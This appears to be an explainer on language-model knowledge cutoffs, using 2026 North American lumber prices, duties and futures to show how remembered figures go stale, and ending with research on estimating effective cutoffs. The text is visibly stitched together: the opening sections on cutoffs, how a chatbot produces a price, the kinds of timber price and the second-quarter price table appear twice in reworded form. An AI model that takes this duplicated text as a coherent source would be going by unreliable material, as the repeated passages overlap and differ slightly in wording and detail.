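# Knowledge cutoffs and out-of-date figures in AI answers about timber prices and other fast-moving markets

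## What a knowledge cutoff is and what a timber price is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on a very large collection of text that ends at some date. The developer usually publishes this date, which is called the model's knowledge cutoff, or stated cutoff. The training text includes nothing written after the cutoff, so a chatbot that runs on the model has no basis for giving a later lumber price, exchange rate or share price unless it gets the number some other way.

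For many questions, such as the boiling point of water, the cutoff hardly matters because the answer doesn't change. It matters more for timber, because mills and wholesalers agree new prices every working day and several publishers issue new averages every week. Timber also has no single price. In the third week of June 2026, a thousand board feet of North American softwood lumber stood at US$533 on one widely used measure and US$633.50 on another, and both figures were correct. A chatbot's answer can therefore be wrong because it is old or because it is the price of something other than what the user meant to buy.

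### How a chatbot arrives at a price

Framing lumber is the softwood boards, such as two-by-fours, used to build the frame of a North American house. If a user asks what it costs, a chatbot may produce a number from its weights alone. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the program turns input text into output text. During training, the software has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. Training on articles about lumber changes the weights, but it does not store the prices in a table with their dates. To answer the question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again until the fragments make up a price.

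A remembered figure is a number that a model produces from training alone. It may match a price that many documents repeated or be a mixture of several prices. *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short lesson from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a model's knowledge as solid on widely covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche. The latest weekly lumber average is both recent and niche.

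A number can also come from the conversation. If the user pastes in a supplier's quotation, the model processes it together with the question and can copy the price or calculate with it. The accuracy of the answer then depends on the quotation.

Retrieval means fetching documents or data when a question is asked and answering from them. In web search, the most familiar form, the model writes a query, software sends it to a search engine, and text from some of the returned pages is added to the conversation, where the model can use it like a pasted quotation. The model can then give a price from after its cutoff, though the price can be no more current than the page it came from.

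A live data feed is a connection that returns values directly from an exchange or price publisher. The software requests a particular item, such as the September lumber contract, and receives a value with a timestamp. This leaves much less to interpretation than a web page, which may mention several prices. However, someone has to build the connection, and often someone has to pay for the data.

All of these can produce the same sentence, "framing lumber costs about $520 per thousand board feet". Unless the chatbot gives a source or a date, a reader cannot tell from the wording where the number came from.

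A model does not learn new prices from its conversations with users, because answering a question uses the weights without changing them. A price that a user mentions affects only the rest of that conversation, unless the product saves notes. Some products do, but the software adds those notes to later conversations as text, which also leaves the weights unchanged. Changing the weights takes another round of training, for which the developer has to gather and filter newer text, pay for the computing, and test the result before release. That work takes months, so a model is usually behind the market on the day it comes out. Even after new training, one recent lumber report may not displace the older prices that the model learned from thousands of documents. This is one reason the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model shows knowledge of a given subject, is often earlier than the stated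 one.

### The prices between the tree and the shop

Americans generally use "timber" for standing trees and the logs cut from them, and "lumber" for the boards that a sawmill makes. In Britain, "timber" also covers the boards. So a question about timber prices may concern a forest owner's income or a carpenter's costs, which do not move together.

Stumpage is the price a buyer pays a landowner for the right to cut standing trees. It depends on the species, the size of the trees, the terrain and the distance to a mill that buys them. *Lumber Prices Fall as Housing Market Weakness Weighs on Demand* (St. James, 2026) described timber values as "highly regional", with pulpwood (small logs for paper mills) especially weak in the US South. The survey firm TimberMart-South sells quarterly stumpage prices for that region by subscription.

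Once a tree is felled, it has a log price. The government of British Columbia publishes the province's log prices for free, as one-month and three-month averages. The B.C. Ministry of Forests (2026) warns that individual sales can differ considerably from these averages because of quality or distance to market, and that cedar prices in particular vary with quality. The ministry withholds a separate figure for any product that fewer than three mills reported. Late or revised submissions can also change the numbers after publication, so a three-month total may not match the monthly totals published earlier. Madison's Lumber Reporter, a Vancouver price publisher, offers a separate product for logs on the province's coast.

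North American mills sell sawn lumber by the thousand board feet, abbreviated mbf or mfbm. A board foot is a piece 12 by 12 by 1 inches. An eight-foot two-by-four counts as 5⅓ board feet, so at US$484 per thousand it costs US$2.58. The count uses nominal dimensions, but a finished two-by-four measures 1.5 by 3.5 inches, about a third less wood than the nominal size. For two-by-fours, a price of US$521 per thousand board feet is therefore about US$221 per cubic metre by nominal volume and about US$336 by actual volume.

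Most news reports of "lumber prices" use either a composite price or a futures price. A composite price is a weighted average of the prices of many lumber items, published by a price-reporting agency, which collects prices from buyers and sellers. Random Lengths, which belongs to the agency Fastmarkets, is one of the standard sources. Fastmarkets' *Lumber prices* advertises about 1,600 separate prices by species, grade and dimension, with daily updates on request, and its *Lumber prices continue to drop with wood market cautious amid tariff uncertainty* offers the weekly Random Lengths commentary to subscribers. Its rival Madison's updates 497 lumber and panel prices weekly and publishes its report 50 weeks a year. A single-user subscription starts at US$1,289 a year, according to *Madison's Lumber Prices Index now live on NAHB.org* (Madison's Lumber Reporter, 2026).

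Some of this material is republished for free. With the publishers' permission, Natural Resources Canada's *Current lumber, pulp and panel prices* (2026) shows a few Random Lengths and Madison's prices each week, beside their 4-week and 52-week averages. *Framing Lumber Prices*, a page from the US National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), gives the percentage changes in Madison's index and in lumber futures. The full price lists require a subscription. Training text and web search results are therefore likely to contain the headline averages far more often than the price of, say, a 2×10 in a particular grade.

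A futures price is the price of a standard contract to deliver lumber in a stated month. The Chicago exchange CME runs the market, prices change throughout the trading day, and many financial websites show them free after a short delay. Several delivery months trade at once, and a futures price reported without a month is usually for the nearest one. Barchart's *What are the Prospects for Lumber Prices?* (2026) notes that CME has replaced its old "random-length" contract with a smaller one that has more flexible delivery terms, so an undated futures price may be for a contract that no longer exists. It also notes that trading is thin, with 8,077 contracts outstanding on 27 July 2026, so a few orders can move the price a lot.

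Sawmill companies also publish an average selling price, which is what they received per thousand board feet across everything they sold. It appears in their quarterly reports, which are free and come out some weeks after the quarter ends.

The last kind of price is the retail price, which is what the customer pays. Shops set their own prices by the piece and can change them at any time, so there is no single retail price for an agency to report. Mead Lumber's *Market Update June 8, 2026* (2026) warns that its market graphs are "not to be used as delivered prices". Retail prices also respond faster when mill prices rise than when they fall. NAHB explains that increases reach builders almost at once, because suppliers quote at or near the current market, but decreases can take from a few weeks to a couple of months, while suppliers sell stock they bought at higher prices. During that time,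 even a correct mill price is a poor guide to what a builder will pay.

### Prices from the second quarter of 2026

The figures below all come from April to June 2026, and all are for a thousand board feet.

| Measure | Date or period | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison's Lumber Prices Index | Week ending 5 June | US$521 | Lesprom Network |
| Madison's Lumber Prices Index | Week ending 19 June | US$533 | Lesprom Network |
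| Lumber futures | 18 June | US$633.50 | Trading Economics |
| Random Lengths composite, western spruce-pine-fir | Quarterly average | US$484 | Interfor |
| Random Lengths composite, eastern spruce-pine-fir | Quarterly average | US$554 | Interfor |
| Random Lengths composite, southern yellow pine | Quarterly average | US$463 | Interfor |
| Interfor's average selling price | Whole quarter | C$739 (about US$533) | Interfor |
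| RSMeans framing lumber cost | Start of quarter | US$916.62 | Building Design+Construction |

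## What a knowledge cutoff is and what a timber price is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text that ends at some date. That date, which the developer usually publishes, is the model's knowledge cutoff, or stated cutoff. Text written later cannot have influenced the training, so a chatbot that runs on the model has no basis for giving a later lumber price, exchange rate or share price unless it gets the number some other way.

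A knowledge cutoff hardly matters for many questions, such as the boiling point of water, because the answer doesn't change. Timber prices do change. Mills and wholesalers agree new prices every working day, and several publishers issue new averages every week. There is also no single timber price. In the third week of June 2026, a thousand board feet of North American softwood lumber stood at US$533 on one widely used measure and US$633.50 on another, and both figures were correct. A chatbot's answer can therefore be wrong because it is old, or because it is the price of something other than what the user meant to buy.

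### How a chatbot arrives at a price

A chatbot asked for the price of framing lumber, the softwood boards such as two-by-fours that form the frame of a North American house, may answer from its weights alone. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the program turns input text into output text. During training, the software has the model predict the next fragment of a passage, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. Articles about lumber affect the weights in this way, but training does not store the prices in a table with their dates. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again until the fragments make up a price.

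A remembered figure is a number that a model produces from its training, without looking anything up. It may match a price that many documents repeated, or it may be a mixture of several prices. *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short lesson from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a model's knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche. A weekly average lumber price is a niche topic, and its latest value is always recent.

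A number can also come from the conversation. If the user pastes in a supplier's quotation, the model can copy the price or calculate with it, and the answer is then as reliable as the quotation.

Retrieval means fetching documents or data when a user asks a question, and answering from them. Web search is the most familiar form. The model writes a search query, and ordinary software sends it to a search engine and adds text from some of the resulting pages to the conversation, where the model can use it as it would a pasted quotation. The model can then give a price from after its cutoff, but that price is no more current than the page it came from.

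A live data feed is a connection that returns values directly from an exchange or price publisher. The software requests a particular item, such as the September lumber contract, and receives a value with the date and time attached. This leaves much less to interpretation than a web page, which may mention several different prices. However, someone has to build the connection, and the data often costs money.

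All of these can produce the same sentence: "Framing lumber costs about $520 per thousand board feet." Unless the chatbot gives a source or a date, readers can't tell from the wording where the number came from.

A model does not learn new prices from its conversations with users, because answering a question uses the weights without changing them. A price that a user mentions affects the rest of that conversation but not later ones, unless the product saves notes and feeds them back to the model as text. Changing the weights takes another round of training, for which the developer has to gather and filter newer text, pay for the computing, and test the result before release. That work usually takes months, so a model tends to be behind the market on the day it comes out. Even then, one recent lumber report in the training text may not displace older prices that appeared in many earlier documents.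 The effective cutoff, the date up to which a model shows knowledge of a given subject, is often earlier than the stated cutoff.

### The prices between the tree and the shop

Americans generally use "timber" for standing trees and the logs cut from them, and "lumber" for the boards sawmills make. In Britain, "timber" also covers the boards. A question about timber prices may therefore concern a forest owner's income or a carpenter's costs, which don't necessarily move together.

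Stumpage is the price a buyer pays a landowner for the right to cut standing trees. It depends on the species, the size of the trees, the terrain and the distance to a mill that will buy them. *Lumber Prices Fall as Housing Market Weakness Weighs on Demand* (St. James, 2026) described timber values as highly regional, with pulpwood (small logs for paper mills) especially weak in the US South. Subscribers can get prices for that region from TimberMart-South, a quarterly survey.

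Once a tree is felled, it has a log price. British Columbia's government publishes log prices for free, as one-month and three-month averages. The B.C. Ministry of Forests (2026) warns that individual sales can differ considerably from these averages because of quality or distance to market. Products that too few mills report may be grouped under "Other". Late or revised submissions also change the numbers after publication, so a three-month total may not match the monthly totals published earlier.

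North American mills sell sawn lumber by the thousand board feet, abbreviated mbf or mfbm. A board foot is the volume of a piece measuring 12 by 12 by 1 inches. An eight-foot two-by-four counts as 5⅓ board feet, so at US$484 per thousand it costs US$2.58. Board-foot counts use nominal dimensions, but a finished two-by-four measures 1.5 by 3.5 inches and contains about a third less wood than its name implies. A price of US$521 per thousand board feet therefore converts to about US$221 per cubic metre using nominal dimensions, or about US$336 per cubic metre of the wood actually in a two-by-four.

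Most news reports of "lumber prices" use either a composite price or a futures price. A composite price is a weighted average of many lumber items, compiled and published by a price-reporting agency. Random Lengths, owned by the agency Fastmarkets, is one of the standard sources. Fastmarkets advertises about 1,600 prices by species, grade and dimension (*Lumber prices*) and offers subscribers the weekly Random Lengths commentary (*Lumber prices continue to drop with wood market cautious amid tariff uncertainty*). Madison's Lumber Reporter, a competitor in Vancouver, updates 497 lumber and panel prices weekly and issues its report 50 weeks a year. Access for a single user starts at US$1,289 a year, according to its *Madison's Lumber Prices Index now live on NAHB.org* (2026).

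Some of this material is republished free. With the publishers' permission, Natural Resources Canada's *Current lumber, pulp and panel prices* (2026) shows a few Random Lengths and Madison's prices each week, beside their 4-week and 52-week averages. *Framing Lumber Prices*, a free page from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), the American builders' trade body, gives the percentage changes in Madison's index and in lumber futures. The full price lists require a subscription. Training text and web search results are therefore likely to contain the headline averages far more often than the price of, say, a 2×10 in a particular grade.

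A lumber futures price is the price of a standard contract to deliver lumber in a stated month. The contracts trade on the Chicago exchange CME. Prices change throughout the trading day, and many financial websites show them free after a short delay. Several delivery months trade at once, and "the" futures price in a report is usually the price for the nearest one. Barchart's *What are the Prospects for Lumber Prices?* (2026) recounts that CME replaced its old "random-length" contract with a smaller one that has more flexible delivery terms, so an undated futures price may be for a contract that no longer trades. Barchart calls the new contract illiquid, with 8,077 contracts outstanding on 27 July 2026. In an illiquid market, a few orders can move the price a good deal.

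Sawmill companies also publish an average selling price, which is what they received per thousand board feet across everything they sold. It appears in their free quarterly reports, some weeks after the quarter ends.

The last kind of timber price is the retail price, which shops set by the piece and can change at any time. Dealers know that it can be confused with market prices. Mead Lumber's *Market Update June 8, 2026* (2026), for example, warns that its graphs are "not to be used as delivered prices". NAHB explains that builders can pay more as soon as mill prices rise, but may wait from a few weeks to a couple of months to pay less after a fall, because prices must stay low long enough to bring down the supplier's average cost. During that wait, a correct mill price is a poor guide to what a builder pays.

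### Prices from the second quarter of 2026

The differences between these measures are easiest to see within a single quarter. Two notices from Lesprom Network, a trade news service, give Madison's index: *Madison’s Lumber Price Index holds at $521 per mfbm* and *Madison's Lumber Prices Index rises 2% to $533 mfbm* (2026). Trading Economics' *Lumber Hits 34-week High* (2026) gives the futures figure, which agrees with Barchart's account of the CME contract. The *Second Quarter Report* (2026) from Interfor, a sawmill company based in British Columbia, gives both the company's average selling price and the Random Lengths composites. The closest figure to a buyer's price is an entry in RSMeans, a construction-cost database, reported in Building Design+Construction's *Framing lumber costs spike 5.11% in Q2, according to Gordian data* (2026).

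| Measure | Date or period in 2026 | Price per thousand board feet |
|---|---|---|
| Madison's Lumber Prices Index | Week ending 5 June | US$521 |
| Madison's Lumber Prices Index | Week ending 19 June | US$533 |
| Lumber futures | 18 June | US$633.50 |
| Random Lengths composite, western spruce-pine-fir | April–June average | US$484 |
| Random Lengths composite, eastern spruce-pine-fir | April–June average | US$554 |
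| Random Lengths composite, southern yellow pine | April–June average | US$463 |
| Interfor's average selling price | April–June average | C$739 (about US$533) |
| RSMeans framing lumber cost | Start of the second quarter | US$916.62 |

In the week of 19 June the futures price was 19% above Madison's index, although Madison's builds the index from the same species as the futures contract. The terms of sale probably explain part of the gap, because the index averages current wholesale prices, while the futures price is for later delivery on the exchange's conditions. The two can also move in opposite directions. For 26 June, NAHB reported that Madison's index was up 0.9% on the week and 6.5% on the year, while futures were down 1.2% and 0.5%. A chatbot that says lumber has become more expensive since last summer is therefore right about Madison's index but not about futures.

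Region and species matter about as much. Eastern spruce-pine-fir averaged US$91 more than southern yellow pine over the same three months, and a careless reader could take either figure for "the Random Lengths composite". A single item can also differ from the average that contains it. Madison's Lumber Reporter's *Lumber Prices and US Housing Starts Update* (2026) put the index at US$497 for the week ending 13 February and its benchmark item, a western spruce-pine-fir two-by-four, at US$466. Markets outside North America have different price series. In October 2026, Fastmarkets began formal assessments of Nordic sawn timber delivered to Germany, France, the Benelux countries and the UK.

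Interfor's figure is the easiest to misread. Its results announcement of 6 August gave the selling price as "$739 per mfbm" without specifying the currency, and further down gave changes in benchmark prices in US dollars (Interfor, 2026). The full report states that all figures are in Canadian dollars unless otherwise noted. Readers can't infer the currency from the company's location, because West Fraser (2026), a Vancouver competitor, reports in US dollars. At the quarter's average exchange rate, Interfor's price converts to US$533, so reading the 739 as US dollars overstates it by nearly 39%. At the 30 June rate, the price converts to US$520.

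At the average rate, Interfor's price equals Madison's index for 19 June only by coincidence. Interfor's figure includes duties, tariffs and freight, and almost half of the company's production that quarter came from the US South, whose pine is not among the species Madison's lists for its index. If Interfor sold more southern pine and less eastern spruce next quarter, its average could fall even if no prices changed.

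The RSMeans cost is far above every other figure in the table. NAHB estimates that a new single-family house takes roughly 15,000 board feet of framing lumber, which would cost US$7,815 at Madison's price for 5 June and US$13,749 at the RSMeans cost. A builder who budgets from a correct wholesale figure may still be several thousand dollars short.

An answer therefore needs a quantity, a unit with its currency, a place and a date before anyone can check it. "Framing lumber costs about $520 per thousand board feet" is accurate for Madison's index in the first week of June 2026 and, after conversion at the closing exchange rate, for Interfor's sales in the second quarter. But it is more than US$100 too low for futures on 18 June, and it would mislead a contractor pricing a house in Georgia.

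## How fast a remembered timber price becomes wrong

Once an answer carries a date, a reader can ask how far the market is likely to have moved since. The age of an answer is the time between the model's effective cutoff, the last date its training data covers the subject well, and the date of the question. The published cutoff can be later than the effective one, which makes an answer look fresher than it is. Suppose a model has a published cutoff of January 2026, but its training data on lumber thins out after September 2025. A price that the model gives from memory in December 2026 is then about 15 months old, although the published cutoff suggests 11.

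A short formula gives a rough idea of how large the error in an old price is likely to be, but nobody can tell from its age alone whether the price is now too high or too low.

### The random walk

Economists often treat a market price as a random walk, in which each change is independent of earlier changes and is as likely to be up as down. They usually apply this to the natural logarithm of the price, because a given change in the logarithm is the same percentage change whether lumber costs US$300 or US$1,500. A log change of 0.05 is a rise of 5.1% or a fall of 4.9%, so small log changes can be read roughly as percentages. This approximation is poor for large changes, such as a log change of 0.5, which is a rise of 65% or a fall of 39%.

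The formula uses the age of the answer in years, t, and the yearly volatility, s, which is the standard deviation of the change in the log price over one year. If changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. When changes are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, so the variance after t years is s²t and the standard deviation is s√t. A figure four times as old is therefore only about twice as wrong on average.

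For a normal distribution, the mean absolute change, ignoring its direction, is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.8s√t. The chance that the old price is still within a margin k of the current one is

2Φ(k/(s√t)) − 1.

Here k is the largest log error the user will accept, and dividing it by s√t expresses it in standard deviations. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The lower tail, below −z, has probability 1 − Φ(z), so the probability that the quantity lies between −z and z is Φ(z) − (1 − Φ(z)) = 2Φ(z) − 1.

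With an illustrative volatility of 35% a year and a margin of about 5%, s = 0.35 and k = 0.05. After one month, t is 1/12 and s√t is 0.101, so the margin is 0.495 standard deviations. Φ(0.495) is 0.69, which gives a 38% chance that the old price is still within the margin. After eighteen months, s√t is 0.429 and the chance is 9%.

All this assumes that the model remembered the right price. If the remembered price has an error with standard deviation r, the total standard deviation becomes √(r² + s²t). With r at 10%, the chance after one month falls from 38% to about 27%, while after eighteen months it barely changes. Poor recall therefore matters most for a recently trained model, because for an older one the market's movement adds much more error than poor recall does.

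### How volatile lumber is

The result depends heavily on s, and public figures give only a crude estimate of it. The method is to square the log price change between two dates, divide by the number of years between them, average the results over several periods, and take the square root.

Madison's index gives four such periods between late June 2025 and 26 June 2026, using the values already given for 13 February, 5 June and 19 June as the points in between. The starting value, about US$505, is inferred from the yearly rise that NAHB reported. The four changes give an s of about 8%. For futures, three separate monthly changes in 2026 (a rise of 6.6% in the month to 26 June, and the September and October falls described below) give about 22%.

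| Age of the figure | Mean change at s = 35% | Chance of being within 5%, s = 35% | Chance at s = 22% (2026 futures) | Chance at s = 8% (Madison's index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 38% | 57% | 97% |
| 3 months | 14% | 22% | 35% | 79% |
| 6 months | 20% | 16% | 25% | 62% |
| 12 months | 28% | 11% | 18% | 47% |
| 18 months | 34% | 9% | 15% | 39% |

The two estimates rest on only four and three changes. Under the formula's assumptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 23% for the index and from about 12% to 81% for futures. The illustrative 35% is therefore plausible for futures but too high for Madison's index over that year. A monthly series covering several decades, such as the US producer price index for lumber, would narrow these ranges considerably.

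Part of the difference between the index and futures is real. Within an index, rises in some items cancel falls in others, while futures react to news within the hour. The price of a single item in one grade probably moves more than the index and less than futures, so the 8% column is too optimistic for anyone who wants the price of a particular board.

### The formula and actual price changes

In its monthly reviews of agricultural futures, CME Group (2026) reported lumber returns of −4.00% for September 2026 and −7.52% for October. Together they come to about −11%, so a price remembered from the end of August would have been nearly 13% too high by November. At s = 35%, the standard deviation for two months is 14%, so this move was unremarkable. At the index's 8%, it would have been more than three and a half standard deviations, which is a good reason not to use an s from one kind of lumber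 price for another.

These figures are returns on rolling futures, not cash prices. A rolling series switches from each expiring contract to the next and leaves out the price difference between them, so it can fall by a different amount from the nearest futures price shown on a financial website. The direction matched the trade news, since St. James reported a 7% fall in North American lumber prices entering November. By 1 December, St. James (2026), in *Lumber Prices Firm As Winter Demand Remains Soft*, reported that futures had gained during Thanksgiving week. A chatbot relying on information from early November would by then have had both the price and its latest direction wrong.

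Over the same two months, Chicago wheat futures fell 22% and live cattle rose nearly 3%. Oats rose 12.27% in September and fell 17.91% in October, so by November an end-of-August price for oats was only about 8% too high, which made it more accurate than one from the end of September. Gains and losses partly cancel in this way, which is why the expected error grows with the square root of time.

An old lumber price can also be almost right. In late June 2026, a chatbot quoting the futures price from a year earlier would have been only 0.5% out. But according to NAHB, futures had risen 6.6% in the previous month, so a month-old price would have been less accurate. The year-old price was closer by luck, and the user couldn't have known that from the answer.

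The formula also leaves out any steady trend. NAHB's *Building Material Prices 10% Higher than a Year Ago* (2026) reported that the price index for goods used in new home construction did not change between September and October 2026 but was 9.8% higher than in October 2025. In October 2026, a remembered value for this index would have been accurate if it was a month old and about 9% too low if it was a year old. A trend pushes the error in one direction and makes it grow in proportion to time instead of the square root of time. General building costs are more prone to this than lumber, whose price falls about as readily as it rises.

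Sudden jumps are a more serious problem. In early 2025, while traders waited to learn whether the United States would put new tariffs on Canadian lumber, Fastmarkets' *Tariff threat pushes up lumber prices despite average demand* reported a US$61 swing in the May futures contract on a single Wednesday. Even for a contract priced at US$700, that is close to 9%, compared with a standard deviation of 2.2% for one trading day's change at s = 35%. The Random Lengths framing composite rose for the fourth straight time, to US$461, its highest since July 2023. Such a run is some evidence that price changes are not independent, at least in published averages, which take time to reflect news.

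The formula failed during the pandemic. Lumber futures traded below US$300 in early April 2020, closed near US$1,670 on 7 May 2021 and were under US$500 again by late August. At s = 35%, the rise was about 4.7 standard deviations and the fall about 6. Choosing the lowest and highest points after the event exaggerates the surprise, but the assumption still fails. For each to be a two-standard-deviation move, s would have to be about 80% on the way up and 110% on the way down. Volatility changes, and lumber alternates between quiet periods, when the table overstates the likely error, and violent ones, when it greatly understates it. A chatbot with no information from after its cutoff can't determine which kind of period the market is in.

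### Whether prices return to a normal level

The price fall of 2021 also suggests that lumber prices don't drift without limit. High prices encourage mills to add shifts, and low prices make them cut back, which reduces supply and pushes the price back up. West Fraser (2026) announced on 28 October that it would indefinitely curtail a lumber mill in Leola, Arkansas, and a panel mill in Alabama because of continued weak demand. The Leola curtailment removes 225 million board feet of yearly capacity.

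Mean reversion is the name for this pull towards a normal level. In its simplest version, the gap between the log price and its normal level shrinks by half, on average, over a period called the half-life, h. If a = 0.693/h, the standard deviation of the change over t years is

s√((1 − e^(−at))/a),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. For small t this is almost the same as s√t. As t grows, the exponential term vanishes and the error levels off at s/√a.

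With s = 35% and a half-life of one year (again illustrative), the standard deviation after one month is 10.0%, compared with 10.1% for a random walk. After eighteen months it is 34% instead of 43%, and the chance that the remembered price is within 5% of the current one is 12% instead of 9%. After five years the standard deviation is 41%, compared with 78% for a random walk.

Once a remembered price is older than the half-life of mean reversion, a chatbot should use the long-run average instead, if that average is known, because it is a better guess. An old price from a peak or a slump is a particularly poor guide, because the market has had time to move back toward the average.

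For lumber, the choice between a random walk and mean reversion makes little practical difference up to about six months, and the random walk is simpler. Beyond a year, mean reversion is more plausible because mills have time to respond to prices. That judgement is based on the economics and one dramatic episode. A statistical test would need decades of prices, because reversion this slow completes only a few cycles in a decade. The normal level also changes with wages, energy, log costs and import duties, and duties can change in a day. Futures stood at US$633.50 in June 2026, more than twice their price in April 2020, although the contract had changed in between.

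### Duties change in steps

US charges on Canadian softwood lumber stay the same for months and then jump. The US Commerce Department resets two of them through yearly reviews. Anti-dumping duties apply to goods that the department judges to be sold too cheaply, and countervailing duties offset what it judges to be subsidies. The US also charges a 10% tariff on softwood lumber from any country, on national-security grounds, under Section 232 of a US trade law.

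The table shows the "all others" rate, which covers most companies that take part in a review without being examined individually. The 2024 rate comes from the Government of British Columbia's *Softwood Lumber Trade Dispute*, the 2025 rates from Global Affairs Canada's *Frequently asked questions*, and the newest from the same department's *Softwood lumber recent developments*.

| In force from | Combined duties | Section 232 tariff | Total |
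|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2024 | 14.40% | none | 14.40% |
| 12 August 2025 | 35.16% | none | 35.16% |
| 14 October 2025 | 35.16% | 10% | 45.16% |
| October 2026 | 24.75% | 10% | 34.75% |

(The anti-dumping part of the 2025 increase actually began two weeks earlier, on 29 July, and the Commerce Department corrected it slightly in September.)

Whether a remembered figure from a series like this is still right depends on whether a change falls between the model's last good information and the question, not on the series' volatility. The total from November 2025 would still have been exactly right ten months later, but the total from June 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of three after five months. For a shipment with a customs value of US$400 per thousand board feet, the drop from 45.16% to 34.75% cuts the charges by US$41.64, so a cost estimate based on the old total would now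 be nearly 8% too high.

News reports can confuse the dates of separate tax changes. In *U.S. sets tax total for Canadian softwood lumber exports*, Depner (2026) reported on 14 October that the total was almost 35%, down from a combined 45% "announced in August last year". The lumber trade council he was citing had combined two events. The August 2025 announcement brought only the duties, and the tariff followed in October. New duties also don't necessarily apply from the day they are announced. Global Affairs Canada explains that review rates take effect when the final results appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. An importer with a shipment near the border in mid-October would need the date of that notice to know which rate applied.

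A chatbot that gives the latest general rate, 24.75%, can still be wrong about a particular seller because some companies have different rates. The final results set combined duties of 31.11% for Canfor, 25.55% for Resolute and 20.02% for West Fraser, not including the 10% tariff. West Fraser confirmed its figure in its October results. A company outside the review keeps its previous rate, and a new exporter pays 20.23%, a rate set in the original investigation. Lumber certified as coming from Nova Scotia, Prince Edward Island or Newfoundland and Labrador is exempt from the duties but not from the tariff.

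The reviews can also change the duty owed on lumber that has already been imported. Importers pay a deposit at the border, and the final duty depends on a later review of the year in which the lumber arrived. The seventh review, which produced the October 2026 rates, covers 2024. An importer that paid a 14.40% deposit in November 2024 on lumber from a company under review can therefore owe more for that shipment, subject to any court challenge. A statement that the duty was 14.40% may then be correct only for the deposit.

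Another error is to report a preliminary rate as the current one. On 9 April 2026 the Commerce Department announced a preliminary combined rate of 24.83%, but importers went on paying 35.16% (U.S. Lumber Coalition, *Continued Unfair Canadian Softwood Lumber Subsidies and Dumping Confirmed*, 2026). A chatbot that gave 24.83% as the current rate in May would have been more than ten percentage points too low. The same answer in November would have been within a tenth of a point of the final rate. In the summer, NAHB wrote that it expected the new duties in August and put their total at 25.9%, although the two components it listed, 10.7% and 14.2%, add up to 24.9%. A model trained on that page could give the wrong month and the wrong total.

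Some tariffs last only weeks. Xinhua's *Trump modifies scope of 50-pct tariffs on Canadian products* (2026) reported that the United States put an extra 50% tariff on about US$20 billion of Canadian goods on 22 August 2026, and that a proclamation of 23 October would remove plywood sheets from the list a week later. It does not list softwood lumber among the changes. The extra tariff on plywood lasted ten weeks at most, so a model whose knowledge ended in September could still quote it long after it ended.

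## What models remember about past prices and whether they know where that memory ends

The age of a remembered price is counted from the model's effective cutoff, which cannot be determined from the date the developer publishes. Researchers estimate the effective cutoff by testing a model on text or facts from successive dates and looking for the point where its performance drops. They have done this with encyclopedia articles, news events, share prices and economic statistics. None of the tests described here includes a lumber price, so what models remember about lumber has to be inferred from these other subjects.

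### How researchers locate an effective cutoff

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, which is the date of the version that best matches the model. A model can therefore have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and tax law.

They measure the match with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For a passage of N fragments, the perplexity is

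exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. If the model gives every correct fragment a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. At 1 in 2, it is 2. Text that closely resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity, so if an article has changed over the years, the version with the lowest perplexity is probably the one that the training data matched best.

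Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of results in each month, averaged the rest, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. Neighboring months often have similarly low averages, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

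The method gave the right answer for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Perplexity dropped noticeably around that month. RedPajama, a model with openly available training data, was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the articles with the lowest perplexity were from mid-2019, so relying on the 2023 date would have put the model's cutoff for Wikipedia nearly four years too late.

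### Why the effective cutoff is earlier

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched several training collections for near-copies of the Wikipedia articles and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the copies were from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, an archive that periodically copies a large part of the web. Each crawl records whatever is online at the time, including pages that nobody has updated for years and other websites' old copies of Wikipedia articles. A crawl from 2023 can therefore contain article versions from as early as 2016.

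Developers try to remove repeated text before training, but their software can miss copies with small differences. The filtering for C4, a web crawl from 2019, kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. Cheng and colleagues still found two documents in it that differed only in their spacing. Another developer excluded Wikipedia's website from a collection, but copies on other sites got through. Old versions can therefore appear many times, while the latest version usually appears once.

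Removing duplicates can also make the effective cutoff earlier, because the cutoff depends on how much of the remaining text comes from each date. The Pile's makers deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When the researchers tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without these repeats, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff became earlier.

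This kind of check requires open training data. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the institute that develops the open model Olmo, quotes Marone as saying that the team applied the same method to some closed models but could not verify the results. For most commercial chatbots, old copies and failed deduplication are therefore a likely but unproven explanation of an early cutoff.

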